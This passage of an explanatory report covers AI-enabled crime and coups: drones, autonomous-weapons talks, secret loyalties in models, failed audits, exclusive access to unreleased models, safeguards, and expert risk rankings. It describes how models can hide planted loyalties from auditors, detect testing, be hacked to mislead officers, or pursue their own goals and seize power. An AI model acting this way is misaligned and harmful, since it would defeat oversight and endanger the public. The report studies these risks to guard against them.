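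Armed drones can be much deadlier when their users have more resources. Haiti's security forces have used them against gangs, killing at least 1,243 people, including 17 children, in 141 operations between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Human Rights Watch, quoted by Amaya. That is almost nine deaths per operation, compared with about one death for every three incidents in Mexico, although one operation may involve several strikes. Money, training and a willingness to bomb crowded districts may therefore matter more than autonomy for now. A head of state with an army of autonomous machines would be much more dangerous than any gang.

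### The Geneva decision

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start drafting rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will write a text during 2027 and 2028. The members will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

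The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 members can block what most of the others want. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

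Even a binding protocol would affect cartels only indirectly, because they don't sign treaties. It could stop some governments from building large stocks of autonomous weapons, which criminals might steal or buy from corrupt officers. Such theft or sale is a real possibility in Colombia, where the defence ministry presented a locally made attack drone with an autonomous mode in July 2025. A treaty on military weapons would do less to limit commercial drones that criminals modify themselves.

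National rules on sales and registration could cover those drones more directly. In the same month, Colombian ministries proposed a law that would make owners register their drones, require the drones to identify themselves remotely and make it a crime to arm them. The Senate was still reviewing the proposal in October 2025. Under the rules in force when UNMAS wrote its paper, nobody needed authorisation for a drone weighing between 250 grams and 25 kilograms, which includes most of the drones the armed groups use.

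## Seizing political power with AI

A gang with drones can control a village, but ruling a country requires soldiers, police, clerks and broadcasters to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. They needed to capture the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's assault unit, refused to storm it, several army commanders also held back, and the coup collapsed within three days.

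Coup plotters have often found enough willing soldiers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to figures in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, as long as the rest of the army didn't intervene. Coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same.

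Rulers still need helpers after they take power. Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that a general who is good enough to win wars is also well placed to start a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. Software seems to offer them both competence and loyalty. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian broadcaster RT, has noted with approval that some of its presenters don't exist and so need no salary. Such presenters also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she walked onto the evening news with an anti-war sign soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

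In an AI-enabled coup, a group illegitimately seizes state power, using AI to do work that once needed many human supporters. The fewer people the group needs, the less likely it is that one of them will stop the coup by refusing to help.

### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, hacking and running a government, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when the report was published in April 2025. Forethought estimates that AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies of such a system by 2030, if AI by then uses computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

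One danger is a workforce of AI systems that obey the head of an institution above everything else. Such a workforce could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a country under threat from a rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody clearly decides which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. A better rule would be hard to write, because the head of state has real authority over the army, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is.

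AI systems could also have secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve one person or group against their stated purpose. Such a system would do its official job well most of the time, as a spy does, but unlike a spy, it could be run as thousands of copies. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely source of secret loyalties, though an official, an employee or a foreign government could also plant one. If AI systems also help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, so an army that carefully inspected its new robots might miss a loyalty planted several generations earlier.

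Even if no army or ministry adopted AI, a few people could gain power by having much better AI than everyone else. Developers use new models internally before selling them, and they may never sell the most dangerous abilities. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access by citing productivity, and a head of state could demand it by citing national security. Today it is hard for a few people to keep the best models to themselves because many researchers need them to do their jobs, but that obstacle would disappear if AI took over the research.

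How much a lead is worth depends on the speed of progress. If capabilities double every d months, a lead of m months makes a developer's best model better by a factor of

2^(m/d)

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at roughly four months, so a six-month lead would amount to a factor of about 2.8. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would amount to a factor of 64. Better test results don't translate directly into power, since even a brilliant plan needs someone or something to carry it out.

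The three dangers can reinforce each other. A chief executive whose AI staff openly obey every order could tell them to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model. If the company were far enough ahead, no outside auditor would have the skill to find it.

### Routes to power

In a military coup with autonomous forces, the plotters wouldn't have to persuade soldiers. A president or general might just give the order, if the machines had been built to put that person's commands first. An outsider might control the machines through a secret loyalty built into them, or by hacking them. Forethought points out that hacking an entire army would become easier if one AI company's systems had designed most of its machines, because those machines could share the same flaws.

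A group could seize power with a force it built itself, even if the state's army had no AI. Today, raising an army takes so many people and so much time that somebody notices. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its own research and then its factories, becomes enormously rich, and has its robots build thousands of small drones when the government tries to break it up. A head of state could do something similar by misusing military purchasing to equip a personal guard.

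An elected leader may not need an armed force to seize power. Leaders have often dismantled the checks on their power one at a time from within the political system, which political scientists call democratic backsliding. Governments hold many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use those powers against opponents, for example by auditing the taxes of everyone who donates to the opposition. The leader could also use AI to replace officials who might refuse orders or talk to journalists, including officials in bodies meant to restrain the government, such as electoral commissions.

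| Route | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Military coup | Autonomous machines make up enough of the armed forces to win. They obey one person, openly or secretly, or someone can hack many of them at once. Human units can't or won't intervene. |
| Privately built force | One group has a long lead in AI. Its robots can design and make weapons with hardly any human workers. It has the land, energy and materials it needs, and the government notices too late. |
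| Dismantling of checks by an elected leader | AI does much of the civil service's work and puts the leader's orders above the law. Courts, legislators and voters fail to stop this, and the police and army accept the result. |

Researchers disagree about who is most likely to try to seize power with AI. According to *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, some mainly fear the head of an AI company and others a head of state. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Most of that probability comes from routes involving a head of government, such as an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader teaming up with a top AI company. The total for routes that involve only a company's leader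 is lower, at about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and step in.

Some of these numbers are gut estimates, and the rest come from a simple model whose inputs are gut estimates. The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would get about 12% from these routes.

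### How many of the conditions hold

Armed forces are buying a lot of AI, but mostly for work other than fighting. The potential value of the US defence department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, according to Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026). The contracts covered intelligence analysis, logistics, cybersecurity and strategic planning. None of those uses lets a president replace soldiers, though the figures are three years old and don't show how much authority the software has.

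Dependence on AI for information could become dangerous sooner. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers use the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often succeed because they look inevitable, so this plot could work even with an entirely human army. Officers would still have to believe the adviser without checking with colleagues.

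Civil services also use AI widely, mostly as an assistant. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees used it daily or several times a week. Autocratic governments have bigger plans, though these aren't evidence that AI can do the work. Russia's digital development minister has said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

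Officials can resist being watched as well as being replaced. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records in over 150 government databases to detect corruption. It flagged 8,700 officials for embezzling money or favouring relatives. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

AI companies have gone further than any other institutions in replacing human work with AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude writes over 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems, and that it led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People at the leading companies still set the overall direction of research and decide what to release.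 But if someone tampered with a model, fewer colleagues would now be able to notice.

Outside auditors have had little success at finding hidden loyalties in AI models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, researchers trained test models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances, then tried to detect the loyalty from the models' answers alone. Detection improved when the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, but it stayed low. Checking the training data worked better, but outside auditors can do that only if the developer lets them. The test models were much smaller than the leading commercial models, so the results don't show how well a loyalty would stay hidden in those.

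Pistillo and colleagues report a similar problem with large models. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish commercial models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Models are also getting better at detecting when someone is testing them.

Repeating an audit helps only if the audits differ. If one audit has a 20% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, five independent ones together have a 67% chance. But five auditors who all ask the same kinds of questions will probably miss the same things, and their combined chance could stay close to 20%.

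*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that a secretly loyal model has to favour somebody in particular, which gives auditors something to look for that ordinary misalignment does not. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme persistently on someone's behalf, though they expect this may change soon. One widely used frontier model has already shown an open bias towards one person, regularly looking up that person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Outsiders noticed the bias, so it was not well hidden, and it could have arisen without anyone planning it.

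The evidence for exclusive access grew stronger during 2026. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and it had no plans to sell. The model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but it was a smaller improvement than Claude Mythos had been earlier in the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By late November the gap seemed much larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources, who said that the two companies had models "far more powerful" than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for over 150 years.

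Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because they had struggled to control the newest ones in tests. This would keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it would also leave a few people with abilities that nobody else has. However, at least two companies have such models, so neither has exclusive access, and people trying to seize power couldn't rely on a model that its own developers can't control.

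### Objections and replies

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing "hard power", meaning control by military force, is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. The paper is about rogue AI, but part of its argument also applies to human plotters, who would have to defeat or neutralise armies too. Human plotters do have some advantages over a rogue AI, since a president already commands an army and a company can legally own factories. Ajeya Cotra, whose opposing view Steckler quotes, thinks governments and militaries may come to depend completely on AI systems, in which case whoever controlled those systems would already control military force.

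A new ruler also needs people to accept the new government, or at least to keep working for it. Forethought argues that strikes and civil disobedience would lose their effect once AI could do the strikers' jobs, but this holds only if automation is nearly complete. If AI does 90% of the work in a country's power stations and people do the other 10%, which is essential, a strike can still cut off the electricity.

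Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI also makes rulers depend on the engineers who maintain and retrain it. A ruler can't judge whether those engineers are doing their jobs honestly. If a rival made them an offer, they could delay a few alerts and leave the ruler without warning at the critical moment. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that brought down the emperor Nero by abandoning him for a rival. Russia seems to have recognised its dependence on IT specialists. When they began leaving in 2022, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription.

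Many rulers would also depend on foreigners for AI. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant AI data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the order.

Depending on a few engineers is still an improvement for a ruler who used to depend on a whole bureaucracy. If each person had a 5% chance of turning disloyal, there would be about a 60% chance that all ten engineers in a small team would stay loyal, but almost no chance that all the officials in a bureaucracy of a thousand would. The engineers would also be easier to pay well and to watch. But one disloyal engineer could do far more damage than one disloyal clerk. Gunitsky's objection suggests that automated rule is less secure than dictators may hope, but it doesn't show that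 they would be worse off than before.

Competition between AI developers is another obstacle. If several companies have similar models, each can help expose or block a coup that uses another's. Forethought agrees that the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead, but argues that this could happen because training costs keep rising, governments may merge projects for security, and the first company to automate its research could pull away from the others. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, probably because AI helps with the research. This wouldn't create a lead if competitors sped up by the same amount.

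Plotters would also have to trust their AI. Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier developers can't guarantee that their agents are aligned, so an AI that appeared to serve a coup's leader might be pursuing its own goals. Forethought accepts that the leader might hold power only until the AI took it. This risk should worry a billionaire with a comfortable life to lose much more than it will worry a president who expects to go to prison after the next election. A coup that failed in this way would also be little comfort to the public.

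Finally, the AI might refuse to help. Language models complied with most requests to cheat in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, but developers can train them to refuse more serious crimes. Refusal protects the public only if the plotters can't find another model that will comply. Forethought notes that developers keep versions of their models with few safeguards for research, and a senior executive might demand access to one. A government can also change suppliers. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the US defence department cut its use of Claude in the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics said its agreement left broad room for military use. A leader planning a coup could replace a reluctant supplier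 in the same way, though this dispute had nothing to do with one.

### Would rule by AI be worse?

In a post announcing their report *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare a human seizure of power with one by AI. In both cases, people develop superhuman AI and it seizes power, either for a small group or for itself. They call the human version "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". Whoever took over the country that leads in AI might go on to control the world, and Davidson has argued that one person ruling the world might be even worse than an AI doing so.

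One argument for fearing people more than AI is that those who seize power are often ruthless, and some enjoy making their enemies suffer. By contrast, an AI trained to be helpful and honest might keep some concern for people even if part of its training had failed.

The main counterargument is that even a cruel dictator usually wants other people around, if only to have someone to rule, while an AI with goals unrelated to human welfare might have no reason to keep anyone alive. Human dictators also die, and their successors may be milder.

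That last point is weaker if AI does the dictator's work. Forethought warns that a ruler could use AI systems to preserve a regime and pursue its goals indefinitely, even after replacing the people who had supported the coup. This would be lock-in, a state of affairs that the people it harms can no longer reverse.

The dispute therefore depends mostly on how likely an AI takeover is to kill everyone, and how likely a human tyranny is to end. Neither kind of rule has a historical precedent. Someone who thinks a misaligned AI would almost certainly kill everyone will see human rule as the lesser evil, while someone who expects it to be fairly benign may not.

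Monitoring AI agents and checking models for hidden goals would help against both AI that tries to seize power for itself and people who try to seize power using AI. Making AI reliably do what its controllers want lowers the first risk, but it also makes AI a better tool for a controller who wants to seize power.

### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought wants developers to train their models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or plant a secret loyalty. It also proposes that armies let no single person control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. For example, orders to a large group of machines could require approval from several officials, or each small group could answer to a different officer. The weapons should also have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning autonomous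 weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

A rule to follow the law is least clear in exactly the situation where it matters most. Suppose a president declares an election invalid and a court disagrees. Forethought considers three ways for an AI to decide what its rules require:

- It could follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, but then those people would have power that nobody else could see in the text.
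- It could defer to a committee, but then the committee could stage a coup.
- It could interpret the text for itself, but then a plotter might exploit a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

Forethought doesn't fully endorse any of these and recommends testing models on an enormous range of unusual cases, including absurd ones.

Audits for hidden loyalties would need access to a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code used to train it. Developers can also make tampering harder by dividing the work between teams, requiring several people to review each change, and recording a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that later changes can be detected. Forethought stresses that these measures must apply to senior executives, who are the most likely culprits and the people best able to demand an exception.

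Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar mixture of secure computer systems, checks on training data, checks on models and monitoring during use, and consider all four seriously underdeveloped. They don't expect market incentives to get the necessary research funded. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to set a common standard for reporting how much review and decision-making AI companies have handed to AI. At present, each company chooses what to publish and how to measure it.

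Buying from several suppliers limits the effect of any one secret loyalty. If an army buys equal numbers of robots from five companies and one company has built a secret loyalty into its robots, the plotters control 20% of them. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the plotters could still win if the other 80% did nothing. The protection also disappears if all five companies used the same AI model to design their robots, so Forethought wants the underlying AI to come from several projects too.

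Wider access to powerful AI would make it harder for one group to gain a decisive advantage, but it would also put dangerous tools in more hands. Forethought proposes different access for different AI abilities. It would share strategic advice widely and give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems. Weapons research would stay restricted, and several government bodies would supervise it. Staff from different teams and outside auditors would all be able to use the best AI for AI research, so that no small group could give an AI system a loyalty that others couldn't detect.

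Anthropic did something similar with hacking tools in 2026, when it gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix flaws in widely used software. That helped defenders prepare, but it also let one private company choose which defenders got the tool.

Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that some can't be undone without other people's cooperation. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, and legislators who receive regular reports will object if the reports stop. Many potential plotters may also be opportunists, who would never look for a chance to seize power but might take one that arose.

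Developers have written some of these ideas into the published rules for their models. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. It gives the same reason as Forethought, that such seizures have always needed many people's help, and says Claude should refuse as a soldier or official might. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, prohibits using them for persecution, mass surveillance or undermining people's participation in civic life.

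These documents cover only the first kind of safeguard, rules on use. Audits, shared access and a choice of suppliers depend on what companies and governments decide. Anthropic's constitution also applies only to its general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A plotter inside an AI company would have good reason to use a model that the published rules don't cover. Forethought therefore wants security measures that stop even the chief executive from using such a model unobserved.

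## How the scenarios have been ranked

No group has yet used AI to take over a country, while the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025. Deciding which danger deserves more attention means comparing a common harm of roughly known size with an enormous one that may never happen. Researchers have tried to do this with workshops, surveys and records of past incidents, and their rankings differ.

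### Eighteen crimes on a grid

In February 2019, 31 people at a two-day workshop organised by University College London ranked crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the police, defence and other public bodies, and seven from private companies. The workshop took place more than three years before ChatGPT came out. During the workshop, it was reported that the makers of a new text generator thought it might be too dangerous to release.

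The delegates worked in six groups and rated each crime on four measures. Harm meant damage to victims or society. Profit meant how well the crime achieved the criminal's aim, such as money or terror. Achievability meant how feasible the crime was. A high "defeatability" rating meant, despite the name, that the crime was hard to stop.

For each rating, a group sorted cards into seven columns running from least to most worrying. The middle column had room for four crimes and the columns at each end for only one. The organisers turned the columns into numbers from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' results and rescaled them so that all four ratings had the same spread. After merging similar crimes they had 18, and they gave each one an overall score:

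min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second how much it matters if it does. Because the score is the smaller of the two, a crime ranks highly only if both sums are high. That makes some sense for a police force with a limited budget, which can ignore a terrible crime that nobody can commit. However, it also lowers the rank of crimes that are difficult but possible, as two invented examples show.

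| Invented crime | Achievability + defeatability | Harm + profit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing control of a country's payment system | −2.0 + 0.5 = −1.5 | 2.5 + 2.0 = 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Sending fake requests for delivery fees | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 | −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fake delivery fees rank well above the attack on the payment system. Rating the attack as more harmful wouldn't change its score, because its difficulty sets the score. If the organisers had added up all four ratings instead, the attack would have scored higher, 3.0 to 2.5.

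The grid also doesn't show the size of the differences between crimes. A crime a thousand times as harmful as the next one could be only one column to its right.

Impersonation with fake audio or video ranked first. The other five crimes in the highest group were tailored phishing, large-scale blackmail, fake news written by AI, attacks on AI-controlled systems such as power networks, and the use of driverless vehicles as weapons. Stalking ranked near the bottom, along with fake reviews, forged art and small burglar robots.

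### How the 2019 ranking has held up

Tailored phishing deserved its place on the workshop's list. For a few cents, AI now writes personalised emails that fool people about as often as an expert's do. Impersonation's place is harder to judge. Investment fraud accounts for far more of the AI-linked losses reported to the FBI than do calls imitating a relative in distress. Fake videos of celebrities contribute to the investment losses, but so do weeks of friendly messages, which the workshop did not list separately.

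The delegates thought large-scale blackmail would be profitable but hard to carry out, because a gang would need a lot of data and several AI techniques working together. One language model agent can now do much of that work. The delegates put AI-driven cyberattacks in the middle group, partly because they weren't sure such attacks were feasible, and that ranking now looks too low. Driverless vehicles, however, have not become a common terrorist weapon.

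Delegates also ranked autonomous attack drones in the middle, because they expected physical barriers to stop many of them. Barriers may protect a prison or an airport, but they are little use to a Colombian village. The drones that attack such villages still have human pilots, though, so these attacks don't contradict the delegates' ranking of autonomous drones.

The delegates rated stalking low for harm because each stalker usually has only one victim, though the organisers acknowledged how badly the crime can damage that person. A crime can still be very common even if one offender can't scale it up. If 100,000 people each stalk one victim, the total harm may exceed that of a single spectacular attack. The stalking category also included apps that help repressive societies enforce their social norms, so one of the few forms of state surveillance the delegates discussed was in a category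 they rated as small-scale.

The 18 crimes did not include price-fixing or the seizure of a government. The organisers had allowed delegates to include acts that were still legal, so these omissions probably reflect who attended and what they thought of as crime. The organisers said that current events, including worries about election interference, had influenced the ratings.

### What 272 experts expected

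Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed far more people and included the concentration of power. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries and considered 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

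For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

If nothing changed, the experts on average estimated a 21% chance of catastrophe from cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and an 18% chance from power centralisation. With practical measures, the estimates fell to 12% and 11%. The margins of error for the first two figures are wide (roughly 15% to 28% and 12% to 25%), so the survey can't reliably show which risk is greater.

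Neither fraud nor a category combining disinformation with surveillance was among the five most severe risks. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from each between 5% and 10% if practical measures were taken.

The researchers also asked every expert to pick the three risks that worried them most. This produced a slightly different order.

| Category in the survey | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with practical measures | Experts in this field | Share of all experts naming it a top-three concern |
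|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 12% | 84 | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 11% | 80 | 23.5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 5% to 10% | 96 | 22.1% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 5% to 10% | 93 | 21.6% or less |

Disinformation and surveillance ranked third of the 24 risks on this question but did not make the top five for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may notice some risks more when those risks lie outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure. The University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers helped run the survey, reported that the experts also thought fraud and scams could reshape business and society without becoming catastrophic.

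### What counted as a catastrophe

A harm reached the top level of the scale if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or produced a total surveillance state or "authoritarian lock-in". If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it by the worst one, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey with the University of Queensland.

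These outcomes differ greatly in severity. A loss of $100 billion is about $300 for each American, and a country can recover from it. Saeri and colleagues accept that lock-in might be classed with 100 million deaths rather than one million. An 8% chance of catastrophe from fraud and an 11% chance from power centralisation could therefore be dangers of very different sizes.

The financial threshold of $100 billion also makes fraud hard to rank. The Consumer Federation of America's yearly estimate of losses from all online scams and crimes against Americans is already above it, although the same method puts losses linked to AI far below it. The ranking also depends on whether experts count losses over several years. If fraud cost $20 billion a year, an expert who added up the losses would call it a certain catastrophe because they would reach $100 billion after five years, but an expert looking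 for a single $100 billion event would not count it at all.

The researchers first set the threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it after a trial run with six experts, because some estimates of current damage were already higher. The level below catastrophe still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

### Who rated what

Apart from the question about their top three concerns, the experts rated only risks they knew about. The 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons and the 18.0% for power centralisation therefore come from partly different people, though the restriction is sensible when a question needs technical knowledge. Someone who thinks a danger is trivial is also less likely to spend a career on it. Some participants volunteered through a public form, which may have attracted people who were already worried. Of those who gave their region, 79%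 were in Europe or North America.

An average can also hide wide disagreement. If nine experts in ten put the chance of catastrophe at 12% and the tenth put it at 100%, the average would be about 21%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, and that power centralisation was among the more divisive risks because there are no past cases to learn from.

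The categories are a bigger problem for ranking self-interested misuse. The category with the highest figure here groups a ransomware gang with terrorists making a biological weapon and states building autonomous weapons. Mass killing rarely brings money or power, so much of that 21.0% probably reflects misuse by people who aren't after either.

MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines power centralisation as any AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups that leads to an unequal share of the benefits. This definition doesn't require misuse, so it would cover a company that became dominant by selling a better product as well as a coup.

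Surveillance and disinformation also share a single figure, which can't be split between them. If that figure were 8%, surveillance might account for nearly all of it or almost none. Collusion between pricing programs is likewise grouped with other multi-agent risks.

Vasco Grilo raised a different objection in a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), a post announcing the survey. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if the experts had considered every cause of these harms instead of only AI. If they wouldn't change much, AI may not have increased the danger, and people may associate it with every harm just because it is now part of everything. The survey results can't settle this because the experts gave no estimates without AI. A cyberattack costing $100 billion was possible before AI agents existed, so an estimate of how much AI adds to the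 risk would have to subtract that earlier risk.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nothing changed. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining these figures into one total, because the categories overlap and one event could count under several of them. For example, it would be wrong to treat them as 18 independent risks of exactly 10% and conclude that the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 85%.

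Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, as saying they were not claiming that "these things are definitely going to happen". The survey is good evidence that many specialists take both cyberattacks and the concentration of power very seriously, but much weaker evidence that the chance of either is close to 20%.

### Why forecasters give lower numbers

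The experts in the survey study AI risks but have no record of accurate predictions. Superforecasters have such a record, usually on political and economic questions that are settled within a few years. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did.

They also cite forecasting tournaments in which estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the survey's 21.0%. A catastrophe in one of these tournaments had to kill 800 million people, while a million deaths or a large enough financial loss was enough in the survey. Many events would meet only the survey's definition, so the estimates would still differ somewhat even if both groups held identical beliefs.

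Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. But estimates of 2% and 20% would meet that standard yet justify very different policies. The platform question they cite was also about a different outcome, whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

Neither group is an obvious authority. Specialists may have convinced themselves of the danger they study. Forecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened, which works well for elections and recessions but offers little guidance on events that have never happened. Either group might also give different numbers now, because the survey ended before some relevant events of 2026, such as Claude Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of software flaws and the first reported ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent.

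### Plausible, effective, observed

Researchers can ask how much is already known about a particular misuse instead of estimating its probability. Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry proposed asking whether the misuse is plausible (an AI system could do it at all), whether the system is effective (it does the job well), and whether people have been observed using AI this way outside the laboratory.

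Each question requires a different kind of evidence. A single successful demonstration can show that a misuse is plausible. Judging how effective it is requires a comparison, ideally with the tools and people a group already has. Evidence of real use comes from police records, investigations or company logs. The table applies the three questions to the main scenarios.

| Scenario | Plausible? | Effective? | Observed? |
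|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and impersonation | Yes | Yes: emails match an expert's at a tiny fraction of the cost | Yes, in thousands of complaints |
| Break-ins and extortion | Yes | Yes for break-ins, less clearly for getting paid | Yes |
| Surveillance | Yes | Probably: facial recognition seems to prevent some local unrest | Yes, by governments and employers |
| Collusion between pricing programs | Yes | Yes in simulations, less certain in real markets | Probably, at German petrol stations |
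| Economic capture through AI | Yes, if AI can replace most workers | Unknown | Few signs in national statistics |
| Autonomous weapons in criminal hands | Yes | Unknown | Hardly: people still fly nearly all criminal drones |
| Biological weapons used for gain | Developers can't rule out that AI would help | Unknown | No known case |
| AI-enabled coup | Yes, if AI takes over enough military or official work | Untested | No |

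Fraud, break-ins and surveillance have the most evidence behind them. Collusion is less certain because nobody has examined the petrol stations' software. The RealPage case is better documented, but it isn't an example of programs learning to collude by themselves.

A scenario can have a "yes" in the last column without having one in the column before it. The agent behind the 2026 ransomware attack, for example, didn't save the decryption key its operator needed to sell. Criminals sometimes adopt a tool because it is new, and some will later abandon it.

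The table ranks the scenarios by how much is known about them, not by how dangerous they are. Waiting for observed cases is tolerable for fraud, because banks can study the first thousand thefts and block some of the next thousand. But the first successful AI-enabled coup could remove the courts, journalists and legislators who would otherwise respond to it. For coups, it makes more sense to look for evidence about the separate parts, such as how many soldiers an army has replaced with AI and whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty in an AI system.

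### What incident databases can count

Incident databases collect reported cases of harm from AI, so they are mostly useful for checking whether anyone has observed a misuse. The AI Incident Tracker, part of the same MIT project as the survey, covers more than 1,400 incidents, according to MIT Sloan. The FBI received about 16 times as many complaints mentioning AI in 2025 alone. One database entry can describe a campaign with thousands of victims, so the two numbers measure different things, and the number of entries is a poor guide to how many people were harmed.

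A case usually reaches a database of this kind only if somebody notices the harm, suspects that AI was involved and makes the case public, and the people who run the database then find it. Suppose a quiet kind of fraud has a one-in-five chance of passing each of these four steps. Only 16 of 10,000 cases would reach the database. If fake videos of celebrities had a nine-in-ten chance at each step, about 6,600 of 10,000 would reach it. The fake videos would then appear about 400 times as common as the fraud, even if the two were equally common.

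Some of these harms would fail at the first step because nobody would notice them. A tenant cannot tell that landlords' shared software has raised the rent by $25 a month, and a successful secret loyalty is by definition one that nobody has found.

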